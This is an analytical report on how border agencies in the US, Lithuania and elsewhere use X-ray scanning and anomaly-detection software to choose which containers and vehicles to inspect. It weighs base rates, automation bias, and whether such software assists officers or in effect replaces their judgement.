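# Algorithms and Officers in Border Inspection: Flagging Containers or Replacing Judgement

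## How a container is inspected and where an algorithm can enter

Customs and border agencies check that the containers, vehicles and bags crossing a border hold what their papers list and nothing illegal. At seaports, airports, land crossings and rail terminals, they look for drugs, weapons, hidden people, smuggled tobacco and goods on which somebody has avoided duty. They cannot unpack everything, so much of the job is choosing which consignments to scan, which scans to study and which loads to unpack.

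Software now helps choose which containers to inspect. Some programs score declarations and manifests, the documents that list a shipment's contents, sender and route. Others mark suspicious areas in X-ray images. About half of the world's customs authorities already used some mix of big data analytics, artificial intelligence and machine learning, and the other half planned to, according to a joint World Customs Organization and World Trade Organization paper quoted in *The AI revolution is underway, and this is good news for Customs* (Chen, 2022). Chen chairs Nuctech, a Chinese scanner maker, and so has a commercial interest in the trend.

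A *flag* is a signal from software that a particular container, vehicle, bag or declaration deserves a closer look. Its effect varies considerably from port to port. An officer may be free to ignore it in one port and required to pull the container out of the line in another. The absence of a flag may have little effect, or it may allow the container to leave the port.

### One container in Brisbane

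In November 2025 Australian authorities announced that they had seized 65 kilograms of cocaine from a shipping container in Brisbane. The consignment came from Panama, and its papers listed 20 packages of 2,380 wooden slats in total. Tung (2025) reported in *Dogs sniff out cocaine from shipping container* that Australian Border Force officers X-rayed the container, noticed anomalies in the floor and found 108 bricks of a white substance there. Detector dogs helped with the search.

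Inspection begins with *targeting*, in which officers use declarations, manifests and intelligence to choose which cargo to inspect, usually before it arrives. They make this choice without seeing the goods. In Australia, selection is based on intelligence and risk and is "not random", according to *ABF Border Holds*, a freight company's summary of the agency's practice. In Britain, experienced Border Force staff identify the containers to search at port, according to the Home Office's *Media factsheet* (2019).

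Even the agencies find it hard to tell how good these human choices are. In *Border Security*, Benedict (2026) testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, its audit body, about the scanners used by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In 2015 CBP required itself to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containerised cargo. It never clearly defined "high-risk", and its officials told the auditors that they did not know how the agency had meant to measure it. Anyone comparing a ranking program with the officers it might replace would first need that definition.

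The chosen container then goes to a scanner. *Non-intrusive inspection* means examining cargo or vehicles by X-ray, gamma ray or similar means without opening them. Australia does this at Container Examination Facilities. ANAO's *Container Examination Facilities*, an older report by the national audit office, places them in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle, ports that together took around 94 per cent of imported sea containers. The crew at the scanner decides very little, since the targeting officer has already picked the container. In other places, scanning comes before an officer's selection. In Qingdao, Chen writes, a sky rail carries containers through a scanner that X-rays every one of them. At US land crossings, CBP used to scan mainly vehicles that an officer had referred after talking to the driver; since 2020 it has also been putting large scanners ahead of the officer's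 booth. When everything on a lane is scanned, the time of the people who read the images becomes scarce.

An officer or specialist analyst then checks the image for possible contraband or a hidden person and decides whether to release the container or refer it. They can use the shapes and densities in the image, and also the declaration if the agency's systems link the two. A load of timber slats should look fairly regular, and anything packed inside the container's floor should show up as an irregularity.

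Referral leads to *secondary inspection*, a closer examination that may use smaller scanners, dogs, hand tools or unloading. Benedict lists videoscopes for looking into hard-to-reach parts of a vehicle, baggage scanners for locating the anomaly in a load, and detection dogs. The handler decides where the dog searches and interprets its behaviour. Dogs provide a different kind of evidence from X-rays, which matters because some concealments barely show up on an X-ray. Duret, a manager at the scanner maker Smiths Detection, writes in *Beyond the scan* that Europol has documented cocaine that smugglers had chemically worked into legitimate materials.

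The last step is physical opening, when officers unload the goods and, in a case like Brisbane's, take up the floor. Only then do they find out whether the earlier suspicions were right. It is also the expensive step. According to undated, second-hand figures in *ABF Border Holds*, the agency X-rays about 101,500 TEU of imported containers a year (a TEU is the volume of one twenty-foot container) and physically examines about 14,000, or one for every seven it scans.

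A loaded container has to arouse suspicion at every step before anyone opens it, but a single decision to *clear* it, or let it pass without further inspection, ends the process. Either a person or the software can make that decision. If officers search a container unnecessarily, they find out within hours, but a wrong decision to clear one usually goes undiscovered because nobody inspects it again.

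### Four powers

An agency can give software four different powers over this sequence, and one program may hold several at once.

A customs agency can let software rank the queue. The program scores each declaration or scan, and officers work down from the highest score. They make every decision about the containers they reach. But the queue is often longer than they can finish in a shift, and the score alone determines the outcome for the containers they don't reach.

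Marking an image leaves more to the operator. An *anomaly detection algorithm* is software that marks parts of a scan that differ from how a normal or declared load should look. Smiths Detection sells a related product, iCMORE, which applies object recognition to cargo images to show the operator where a threat may be. The operator still sees the whole image and can look outside the marked area, but whether operators do so has to be tested.

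When a program has the power to clear cargo unseen, it classes a scan or a declaration as low-risk and the container is released without anyone looking at it. Mistakes are least visible under this power. When a program has the power to order an inspection, its flag sends the container to secondary inspection, and the officers there have no say in whether to search it. If the program was wrong, the importer is delayed, the agency loses some hours, and everyone involved knows about the mistake.

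Chen describes a baggage system in China and Thailand that combines these last two powers, using one classification to order the search of some bags and clear the rest. Scanners screen every checked bag before it reaches the carousel. The system puts a radio-frequency seal on any bag it classes as suspicious, and the seal sets off an alarm when the passenger walks through customs, where officers stop them. Passengers whose bags it classes as low-risk walk out.

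Planning documents are often vague about which power an agency intends to give an algorithm. British government slides from September 2025, posted online by the airlines' trade association (IATA, 2025), chart a path from officers who read images at their own port, through professional analysts on a network, to "AI assistance" and finally "AI automated analysis". The slides are labelled as a draft, not government policy. The Australian Border Force has asked suppliers for information on "Automated Threat Detection". Both this phrase and "AI automated analysis" could mean drawing a coloured box on an image or releasing most of a port's traffic with no officer involved.

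The vagueness matters because an agency can unintentionally give its software the power to clear containers. Suppose the software is allowed only to mark images and the rules state that officers make every decision, but officers have time to look only at marked scans. Officers then decide about the flagged containers, and the rest leave because the software didn't flag them. In practice the software clears most of the cargo, even though its official role is advisory. This results from the number of staff on duty, not the software's design.

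### What a flag is worth

Four quantities describe how well such a program works. *Prevalence* is the share of inspected items that contain what the agency is looking for. The *hit rate* is the share of items with contraband that a detector (a person, dog or machine) flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of items without contraband that it flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on prevalence as well as the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, so a detector that performs very well in testing can still have a very low positive predictive value when contraband is rare.

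A hypothetical port receives 100,000 containers, of which 100 hold contraband, a prevalence of 0.1 per cent. Its software has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so it flags 90 of the containers with contraband and 4,995 of the 99,900 without it.

| | Contraband | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
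| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the program's 5,085 flags, 90 are correct, a positive predictive value of 1.8 per cent. With prevalence p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the positive predictive value is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the value depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. For half of its flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the program would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent, less than a fiftieth of its current rate.

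The flags are useful even though only 1.8 per cent of flagged containers hold contraband. A flagged container is nearly 18 times as likely to hold contraband as one that an officer picks blindly. Inspecting the 5,085 flagged containers finds 90 with contraband, while inspecting the same number picked blindly would find about 5. The problem is that officers must inspect some 55 containers without contraband for every one that has it.

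The 94,915 unflagged containers include 10 loaded ones. If officers look only at flagged cargo, the port cannot find a larger share of the loaded containers than the software flags, and any mistakes by officers reduce that share. If the officers recognise 80 per cent of the loaded containers they review, they find 72 and miss 18. Including the 10 that were never flagged, the port misses 28. Training could help officers find some of the 18, but not the 10 they never see. Those 10 are also hard to detect through random checks. If the port opened a random 1 per cent of its unflagged containers, about 950, it would find on average one loaded container in every ten such exercises.

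### Automation bias, compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study automation have good reason to doubt the arithmetic's assumption that an officer filters equally well whatever the machine does. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of a useful aid, commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate (the prevalence) when they traded false alarms against misses. *Abuse* is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard to its effect on human performance. Disuse seems likely at a port with 55 false flags for each correct one, while showing staff only flagged scans comes closer to abuse.

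*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when an image reader passes over a strange container floor because the software drew no box there. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it, as when a reader orders a container unloaded because of something the software marked but the declaration plainly explains.

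*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that did much to popularize these terms, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes its design. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told these students that the aid was imperfect and that their instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

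Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

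The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The paper's abstract leads with the unaided group's advantage, which appeared on the events where the aid failed. The aided students got about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Whether an aid helps therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, and at a border a missed shipment and a wasted search do different amounts of harm.

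The students in that experiment could always have checked the gauges in front of them, but an officer who never receives the unflagged scans cannot check them. Calling the resulting misses automation bias would therefore misplace the blame. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object that the word "over-reliance" can lead managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of such errors.

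A second pair of terms describes how people respond to an alarm and to its absence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students perform a visual detection task with a warning light of varying validity. The students adjusted only partly to the light's quality and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer proposed that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, *compliance*, which is acting when the system gives an alarm, and *reliance*, which is relaxing when it doesn't. He developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

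Compliance and reliance turn out to be linked. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge to monitor. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, some had one that caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and some had one that missed 32 of the 40. The false alarms reduced compliance, as expected, but they also made students keep checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, so reliance fell too. On d′, a measure of how well people tell signals from noise where zero is guesswork, students scored 2.04 with the aid that raised false alarms, 2.61 with the aid that missed failures, and 3.03 with no aid. The groups were small. Still, more than half of the alarms in the false-alarm condition were correct, far more than 1.8 per cent.

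If this carries over to a port, officers there might come to distrust the software both when it flags a scan and when it doesn't. But they can't act on their doubts about unflagged scans if the workflow relies on the software and never shows them those scans.

### Assisting officers or replacing their judgement

One argument for keeping software as an assistant is that officers can dismiss many false flags without unloading the container. If every flag led directly to an inspection, the invented port would unload 5,085 containers to find 90, and the other 4,995 would be innocent. An officer who first looks at the image, reads the declaration and recognises an engine block can dismiss many of those flags in minutes. The officer also has information that the scan lacks. Duret sells software that assists officers, but his list of this information is fair. It includes declarations, intelligence,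 routing, previous inspections and knowledge of new concealment methods. He concludes that people should decide what the information means and what to do about it.

Smugglers also adapt, so a program that has learned last year's hiding places may do badly with this year's. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, a paper on decision aids, states that full automation often suits rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail, but is less suited to changing environments with many outside influences. Supporters of assistance can accept all of Skitka's findings on automation bias, since her aided students did better overall and the remedy for their omissions would be to make sure that officers keep reading unmarked images.

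The case for replacement starts from the finding that adding a person can make a good detector worse. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a stand-in for luggage screening, with a red or green cue before each image. Following the better cues blindly would have given a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03. Students who had both the cue and the image reached 2.05 in their first block of aided trials and 2.39 in their second. With the weaker cues, students reached 1.64 and 1.46, while the cue alone would have given 1.93. The students relied too little on the cues and too much on their own eyes. However, the task favoured the machine, since half of the images held a target and the students had no manifest, tip or knowledge of the shipper.

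Vendors report something similar from cargo images. In a contest that Chen describes, software beat human readers on detection, except for experts with more than ten years' experience, who did slightly better. People took 45 times as long per image. He gives no false-alarm rates, and without them a high detection rate shows little, because a program could achieve one by flagging every image.

Speed may be the better argument for letting software clear containers. Much cargo now passes unexamined, and at US land ports CBP does not always have the staff to read the scans it could take. Without the software, nobody would examine that cargo at all. In the invented port, software that reads all 100,000 scans lets 10 loaded containers through. Officers who never misread a scan but had time for only 5,000, chosen at random, would let through about 95. Real officers use targeting, so they choose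 better than at random, but an agency can learn how much better only by also opening some containers that nobody suspected.

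## United States land ports: more scans than officers can read

At US land borders, CBP has been installing X-ray scanners faster than it can find officers to read the images. It wants software to help, and its planning documents describe programs that would mark images for officers and later clear some traffic on their own. In fiscal 2024 (the twelve months to September 2024), about 98.4 million passenger vehicles and 13 million commercial vehicles entered the country through 115 land ports, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit of the scanning programme.

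### Moving the scanner ahead of the booth

CBP began using large scanners in 1996 and put most of them in secondary inspection, where they scanned only vehicles that booth officers had referred. In fiscal 2020, CBP scanned 2 per cent of passenger vehicles and 16 per cent of commercial vehicles at the border with Mexico.

That year it also began to install drive-through portals ahead of the booths. Cars pass through low-energy portals, whose X-rays penetrate about 4 inches of steel and are weak enough for people to stay in their seats. Trucks pass through multi-energy portals, which use weak X-rays on the cab and a range of energies on the trailer. Truck drivers no longer have to get out and wait elsewhere, so the line moves faster. Drivers who object can take an opt-out lane, and port officials then decide how to inspect them.

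Each image goes to a command centre, where an officer looks for anomalies and sends a finding to the officer in the booth. If the officer reading the image wants a closer look, the booth officer refers the vehicle to secondary inspection. If the reader finds nothing, the booth officer still does the usual interview and may refer the vehicle for some other reason, so the reader's finding alone cannot admit a vehicle to the country.

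CBP officials told GAO that they were considering regional command centres, which would let officers at a quiet port read a busy port's images. By January 2026 the standard description of the new portals included remote centres. Diane Sabatino, the acting head of CBP's Office of Field Operations, which runs the ports, gave that description at the hearing where Benedict also testified.

### Portals without readers

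The portals have raised the share of vehicles scanned, though from a low base. In fiscal 2024 CBP scanned 8 per cent of passenger vehicles and 27 per cent of commercial vehicles at the southwest border, and by February 2025 officials put the shares at 9 and 32 per cent. Congress had required a plan for scanning everything by 2027. Sabatino's target was lower, at 40 per cent of passenger vehicles and 70 per cent of commercial vehicles by the end of September 2026.

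Unfinished construction explains part of the shortfall. As of February 2025, 52 of the 153 large systems that CBP planned for land ports were fully operational, and it expected to finish the last one in December 2029. CBP estimated that full scanning on both borders would take 434 such systems. Its plan also left out nine passenger crossings that carry 38 per cent of the southwest border's passenger traffic. San Ysidro in California, the busiest of them, has no room for portals ahead of the booths.

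Staffing explains another part. When GAO's auditors visited ports in all four field offices that had portals by 2024, officials in each office said they did not always have enough staff to use them fully. At one port, CBP had supplied the portals but not the extra officers to read the images, and some of the truck portals were idle when the auditors visited. Breakdowns made things worse. CBP wanted each large scanner to be available 95 per cent of the time, but only 51 per cent of them met that target.

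CBP reports results on only one of its three main performance requirements, scanner availability. The other two concern what officers inspect. One is the "high-risk" requirement that Benedict criticised for its missing definition. The other is to "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and international mail, but officials told GAO that they did not know what this meant or how to measure it. CBP can therefore report whether its scanners are available, but not whether they cover the traffic it bought them for. Even with good definitions, none of the three requirements would measure the readers' hit rate.

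### One seizure in about 500 referrals

GAO reports how many vehicles CBP officials said went to secondary inspection because of a portal scan, and how many seizures CBP counted in which the portals played a part. These numbers can be used to estimate a rough yield.

| | Passenger vehicles | Commercial vehicles | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals, fiscal 2024 | almost 28,000 | over 15,000 | about 43,000 |
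| Seizures, May 2024 to May 2025 | 48 | 34 | 82 |
| Referrals per seizure | about 580 | about 440 | about 520 |
| Drugs seized | over 1,100 kg | over 9,400 kg | over 10,500 kg |

On these figures, about 0.2 per cent of referrals ended in a seizure. The two periods share only about five months, so the ratio is an estimate. Scanning was growing, so the later period probably had more referrals than fiscal 2024, and the true yield may be lower. But GAO describes the seizures only in terms of drugs and currency, so officers may have found hidden people or undeclared goods that the count leaves out.

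The hypothetical port in the previous section had 55 false flags for every correct one, and these portals had nearly ten times as many per correct flag. Yet officers made these referrals by looking at the images themselves. The southwest border handles about 76 million passenger vehicles a year, so scanning 8 per cent of them means about 6 million scans, some in secondary inspection. Officers referred few of the scanned cars, roughly one in 200. The yield was low because the cars rarely contained anything to find, or because officers rarely found it.

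A program with the invented port's 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 300,000 of those 6 million cars, roughly eleven times as many as the readers referred and more than secondary inspection could handle. CBP would need a program with a false-alarm rate of about half a per cent to send every flagged car straight to a search. At a higher rate, officers would have to dismiss most of the flags first.

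Referrals can be worthwhile even when few of them lead to a seizure. The average truck seizure was more than 270 kilograms, so truck referrals yielded an average of about 0.6 kilograms of drugs each, compared with 0.04 for car referrals. Whether that justifies the searches depends on how long they took, and a referral can mean anything from a few more questions to drilling into a panel.

These figures don't show how many loaded cars the readers missed. Finding 48 would be an excellent result if 50 went through the portals and a very poor one if 5,000 did, but the number of referrals per seizure would be the same in both cases.

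### Did officers choose the right 2 per cent?

The older method appears far more productive. Over 90 per cent of drug seizures in fiscal 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2 per cent of passenger vehicles in secondary inspection, according to a CBP scanning plan that GAO cites. If officers had chosen those vehicles at random, they would have scanned about 2 per cent of the smuggled drugs. So the figure seems to show that booth officers, with their lookout lists and questions, are very good at choosing which vehicles to scan.

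The share of seizures that come from searched vehicles is weak evidence of skill, because officers seldom seize anything from a vehicle they have not searched. It may show only where CBP was looking. If officers had picked 2 per cent of cars by lottery, scanned and searched those, and waved the rest through, all of their seizures would have come from 2 per cent of the traffic, even though 98 per cent of the drugs got past them. The scanner's own contribution is also uncertain, since some of the scanned vehicles were in secondary inspection for reasons that might have led to a manual search anyway.

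The portals are a better comparison because they scan cars that nobody has singled out. GAO counted more than 8,400 incidents in fiscal 2020 to 2024, about 1,700 a year, in which large scanners helped officers find contraband or hidden people. The portals' 82 seizures in a year are about 5 per cent of that annual average, although the portals probably did most of the scanning of passenger vehicles by fiscal 2024. Scans that followed an officer's suspicion therefore seem to have found much more per vehicle than scans made without any suspicion.

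That is decent evidence that officers select skilfully, but not proof. The 8,400 incidents include weapons, ammunition and finds on trains, so the categories do not match. Portal readers also work while the vehicle is moving towards the booth, and smugglers may avoid lanes with portals. Only random searches of the cars that officers let go would measure their skill directly.

### Sandia's finished algorithms

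Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, worked on image review for CBP before the agency hired companies to do it. Its first such project for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, was a program to find objects in X-rays of packed bags. Forrest (2022) reports in *Developing a comprehensive, adaptive system for large scale x-ray images* that the team spent four months producing images, two months labelling them and six months on a pilot, with rounds of training and more data in between. When the team presented the result, the customers asked whether the program could find something else.

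Sandia concluded that one-off programs would always lag behind the threat, so it designed a chain of modules that CBP could replace separately. One identifies the type of vehicle, another divides the image into wheels, cab and container, others search for particular objects or compare the scan with similar ones, and a final step combines their results. In *Resilient adjudication in non-intrusive inspection with hierarchical object and anomaly detection*, Krofcheck, John and colleagues tried out a version that used the comparison with similar images to check the object detectors. They call the experiments notional and illustrative. The results support the design but do not establish how much contraband it would find at a port.

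Training such a detector takes thousands of labelled images of contraband, and few exist, so Sandia makes artificial ones. Its engineers cut a target out of one X-ray, choose a plausible hiding place in a real scan, and insert the target there using the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how material absorbs X-rays. Each layer lets through a fraction of the rays that reach it, and these fractions multiply. If the cargo at some point lets through 40 per cent and the package 50 per cent, the combined image should show 20 per cent there. Software then matches the noise to the surrounding scan, and a neural network makes the result more realistic. This is a form of *threat image projection*, the insertion of artificial images of contraband into real scans to train or test people or software.

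Sandia tried the method on about 1,000 test images of packed bags. A model trained on both synthetic and original images reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained only on original images and 61.0 per cent for one trained only on synthetic images. The result may not apply to trucks, because large scanners distinguish materials less precisely. Forrest adds that results from large scanners are difficult to share because the data are more sensitive.

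A year later, Forrest's complaint was instead that algorithms were stuck in testing because they had no route to deployment. *Development and Deploying Algorithms and Data for CBP* (Forrest, 2023), his talk to a workshop on contraband, has a slide that reads "The Algorithms are DONE". Sandia had completed an anomaly detection algorithm for the multi-energy portal in about March 2022, but work of this kind remained at level 5 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means that it had worked in realistic tests but not in service. Forrest wanted CBP to give developers lasting access to the ports, treat the software as needing constant upkeep, and accept some risk.

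The slides give little reason to think "done" means the software is accurate. They include one vendor's results on staged images, in which the software found 14 of 15 firearms and raised one false alarm. If each firearm was in a separate image, a program that raised false alarms on 10 per cent of images, a rate far too high for a port, would still raise no more than one in this test more than half the time.

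Forrest also insists that data is not the problem, though access to it may be. CBP's deputy chief AI officer, Joshua Powell, disagreed in remarks carried by HSDF The Podcast, saying that he had a massive amount of uncurated data and needed help picking out what was useful for anomaly detection. Both could be right, since ordinary scans are plentiful but, according to Forrest's 2022 talk, unlabelled. GAO also found that CBP's stand-alone scanners cannot attach the officer's decision to the scan. A program can learn from such an archive what trucks normally look like, but not which of the odd-looking ones held drugs.

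### From the 2023 contracts to the 2026 request

FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border* describes a 2022 privacy document that proposed a CBP pilot for 2023 and 2024, in which companies would work with about a million images of cars and trucks. One of the first algorithms would determine whether a truck or trailer was empty. In the longer term, CBP wanted algorithms to help operators analyse images "and eventually to automate the process", according to Defense Daily's *CBP Releases Draft Solicitation For Anomaly Detection Algorithm For Scanners*.

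DHS's *Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work* (2023) gives the fullest account of that aim. CBP's "desired end state" was a platform that would analyse images autonomously for low-risk trade and travel, and help officers with high-risk and more complex images. In the terms of the previous section, CBP wanted software to clear some scans and mark others. Vendors had to supply algorithms that draw boxes around anomalies and provide explanations for their results. They also had to report how many loaded and innocent vehicles each model classed correctly and incorrectly.

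DHS set no minimum hit rate in the document. It asked for a high true positive rate (the hit rate) "and/or" a high true negative rate, which is the share of innocent vehicles that the program leaves unflagged. A program that never flagged anything would have a true negative rate of 100 per cent, so this rate is a poor guide to whether software can safely clear traffic. To judge that, CBP needs to know how many vehicles carrying contraband the program would let through.

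CBP awarded three contracts for algorithm development in 2023, and a fourth for an independent review of systems and design. *CBP selects Pangiam to develop anomaly detection algorithms* (Bielby, 2023) reported that December that Pangiam was one of the developers. Around early 2025, a CBP spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency and its suppliers were still training the algorithms to move them from testing to "operational readiness". In January 2026, Sabatino said that CBP had allocated more than $1 billion from the previous year's budget law to scanners, artificial intelligence and other support, partly to reduce manual image analysis.

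At the end of April 2026 CBP issued a request for information, asking suppliers for much the same software as in 2023. It wanted to detect anomalies, altered vehicles and contraband, and to check loads against manifests. MeriTalk reported that CBP was also interested in tools that highlight areas of an image and assign risk scores. CBP wanted modules that fit into its own systems, as Sandia had recommended, and gave companies until 30 May to reply. The repetition suggests that the first contracts had not produced everything CBP needed, although agencies also use such requests to survey the market before a larger purchase.

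The statement of work, GAO's audit, Sabatino's testimony and the press reports on the 2026 request contain no accuracy results. CBP may well have some, since it required vendors to provide them and paid for an independent review. Without a published hit rate and false-alarm rate on real traffic, outsiders cannot tell whether the algorithms are better than the officers who read scans, or good enough to use where no officer reads them.

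### "First-line review" and "the most critical asset"

Officials have described the software's role in two ways. In *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, Hysen (2023) told a House subcommittee that having staff review every scan would either slow trade dramatically or require a massive increase in hiring. Algorithms would instead provide "a comprehensive first-line review" and let staff concentrate on riskier shipments. Hysen was chief information officer of DHS, not a CBP official, but his account matches the statement of work. The 2026 request, quoted in Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes of border scans*, instead emphasizes frontline personnel as "the most critical asset" and describes software as a tool in a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which people stay involved in the decisions.

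Both descriptions hold if a reader still looks at the scans that the software does not flag, but CBP then saves reading time only if the marks make each image quicker to read. If readers open only the flagged scans, the software in practice clears the rest. CBP could use risk scores and highlighted areas in either arrangement. The choice is also relevant to whether federal rules class the software as "high-impact" AI.

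CBP could answer that a person stays involved at a land port whatever the software does, because a booth officer meets every driver. In an example Hysen gave from San Ysidro, a model that analyses crossing histories, not scans, flagged a car in less than 1.4 seconds. The booth officer considered the alert and referred the car for a search, which found more than 75 kilograms of narcotics. Hysen credited such models with 240 seizures in 2023 up to mid-September.

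In that example, the software flags the scan, and the officer can weigh the flag against what the driver says. When the software leaves a scan unflagged, the interview is still a separate check on the driver but a weak check on the software, because the booth officer has less than a minute to notice something wrong and cannot see inside the petrol tank. CBP put portals ahead of the booths because interviews miss things. If Meyer's account of reliance holds here, a scan with no finding could make the officer less suspicious than no scan would.

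The statement of work offers a way to reconcile the two descriptions by letting software clear low-risk traffic and having people review the rest. This division is reasonable if CBP can define low-risk traffic. But CBP has not defined "high-risk" for its own requirement, and officials told GAO that the meaning may change over time and between land and sea ports. A border agency has good reason to keep its criteria flexible, but once software can clear low-risk traffic, whoever defines "low-risk" decides which images no officer will see.

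In one seizure that CBP described to GAO, a reader at Calexico, California, noticed anomalies in the scan of a car that had used a lane for trusted travellers, whom CBP has vetted in advance. Officers then found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine in it. Most definitions would have classed the car as low-risk. Good software might have flagged it too, and one case is not enough to tell how common such cars are. Still, CBP should test any clearing program on vehicles carrying contraband through low-risk lanes, where smugglers gain most if the software misses something. Real examples will be scarce, so the test would need staged loads or artificial images.

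Hysen's claim that people could not read everything depends partly on how long each image takes. Sabatino reported more than 17 million scans in fiscal 2025 at land and sea ports, or about 47,000 a day. Scanning every car and truck at the land ports would produce about 305,000 images a day. At one minute each, reading them would fill some 640 eight-hour shifts a day and require well over 1,000 full-time readers, in an office with nearly 34,000 staff. At three minutes each, it would require more than 3,000. The first figure is expensive but conceivable, and the second is closer to the massive increase that Hysen feared. CBP officials told GAO that they had learned from the trial portals how long images take to read, so the agency should be able to make a better estimate.

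In a letter to CBP's commissioner on 23 June, Senator Maggie Hassan called the request for information positive but not sufficient, and asked ten questions to be answered by 7 July (Senator Hassan's office, 2026). She asked what share of vehicles CBP scans, how much of its equipment is unused, how many staff work on scanning, and how many it would need to scan everything with current technology. Some of the ten repeated questions she had sent after a February hearing, which CBP had not yet answered, and none concerned the accuracy of the algorithms.

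## Lithuania and India: software ranks the scans and analysts decide

Lithuanian Customs already runs software much like what CBP has been asking companies for since 2023. The system, DIRVA, ranks X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons by risk and marks suspicious areas for analysts at headquarters. It also records what the analysts did with each case, whereas CBP's stand-alone scanners cannot attach an officer's decision to a scan. Indian Customs gives its officers a similar set of programs, but only for cargo it has already selected as risky.

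### DIRVA step by step

Analysts have around 1,000 images a day to examine when all of Lithuania's border posts are open, according to WTO's *Smarter Screening*, a case study of the system. A single train can have about 60 wagons, each with its own customs papers, and the analysts get up to 30 minutes for the whole train. Before DIRVA, they also had to compare wagon numbers, documents and scanning dates by hand to find the right declaration, and judge for themselves whether each image was good enough to use. The railway scanning posts ran different manufacturers' software, which identified wagons in different ways, and a mix-up could send officers to the wrong wagon while the suspicious one left.

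DIRVA opens a case as soon as a vehicle has gone through the scanner, and first checks whether the image is usable. If it isn't, DIRVA gives a reason for a new scan and the analyst decides whether to order one. DIRVA then identifies the type of vehicle, distinguishing nine categories of railway wagon and road vehicles such as trucks. It picks the detection algorithm for that type, since a normal tank wagon looks nothing like a normal timber wagon.

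It then reads the wagon or vehicle number from the images. Where it has pictures of both sides of a wagon, it compares the two readings. It uses the number to find the declaration and related records, and the scanning date to check the match. Although this step doesn't detect contraband, a wrong match would spoil the rest of the analysis, because the analyst could, for example, be comparing a load of fertiliser with the papers for steel pipes.

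DIRVA looks for anomalies only after this. It gives the vehicle a risk score as a percentage, draws a box around any item that may be undeclared, and ranks the vehicles by risk. An analyst then decides whether officers should physically inspect the vehicle. Staff enter the inspection result, which Lithuanian Customs can use to check the system's performance and retrain it. However, retraining only on inspected cargo causes problems.

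Unless somebody has checked the scores against inspection results, an agency cannot assume that nine in ten wagons scored at 90 per cent hold undeclared goods. Suppose developers trained a program on equal numbers of images with and without contraband, and its scores were accurate for that mixture. A score of 90 per cent would then mean odds of nine to one. At a port where one container in 1,000 holds contraband, the same image would have odds of about nine to 999, or a probability of 0.9 per cent. The ranking would stay the same, so an analyst who works down the list would lose nothing. But an agency that inspected everything above 50 per cent, or released everything below 10 per cent, would be relying on numbers that might be wrong by a factor of 100.

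Novian, a Lithuanian IT company, built DIRVA with the customs service in about two years. Analysts tested pilot versions before the full launch, and users then received one week of training. The total cost was about €2.2 million, including value added tax, warranty and maintenance. The award notice, TED's *Lithuania-Vilnius* (2023), puts the contract at about €1.84 million before tax and dates it to October 2023. Eight companies bid, and Lithuanian Customs scored them on their experts' experience (weight 60) and price (weight 40). Measured detection accuracy was not an award criterion, although the technical specification may have covered it.

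### Thirty seconds per wagon

Much of the time pressure comes from the railway station at Kena. In February 2023 Lithuania began sending all freight trains from Belarus through the border post there because they carried large amounts of contraband. The trains were to avoid the Stasylos crossing until it had a fixed scanner, which the government planned to have by the end of 2024, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Interior's *Freight trains from Stasylos will be diverted to Kena* (2023). Lithuanian Customs now expects the scanner to enter service in 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

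When Kena's own scanner began trial operation, the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2022) reported that it works automatically on trains moving at up to 60 kilometres per hour. If a wagon is about 15 metres long, a train of 60 could pass through at that speed in under a minute. The analysts then have half an hour to read the scans, which is 30 seconds per wagon if one person reads the whole train, or a minute if two people share it. Any time they spend matching papers comes out of the same half hour, so DIRVA's clerical steps would help even if its anomaly detector were poor.

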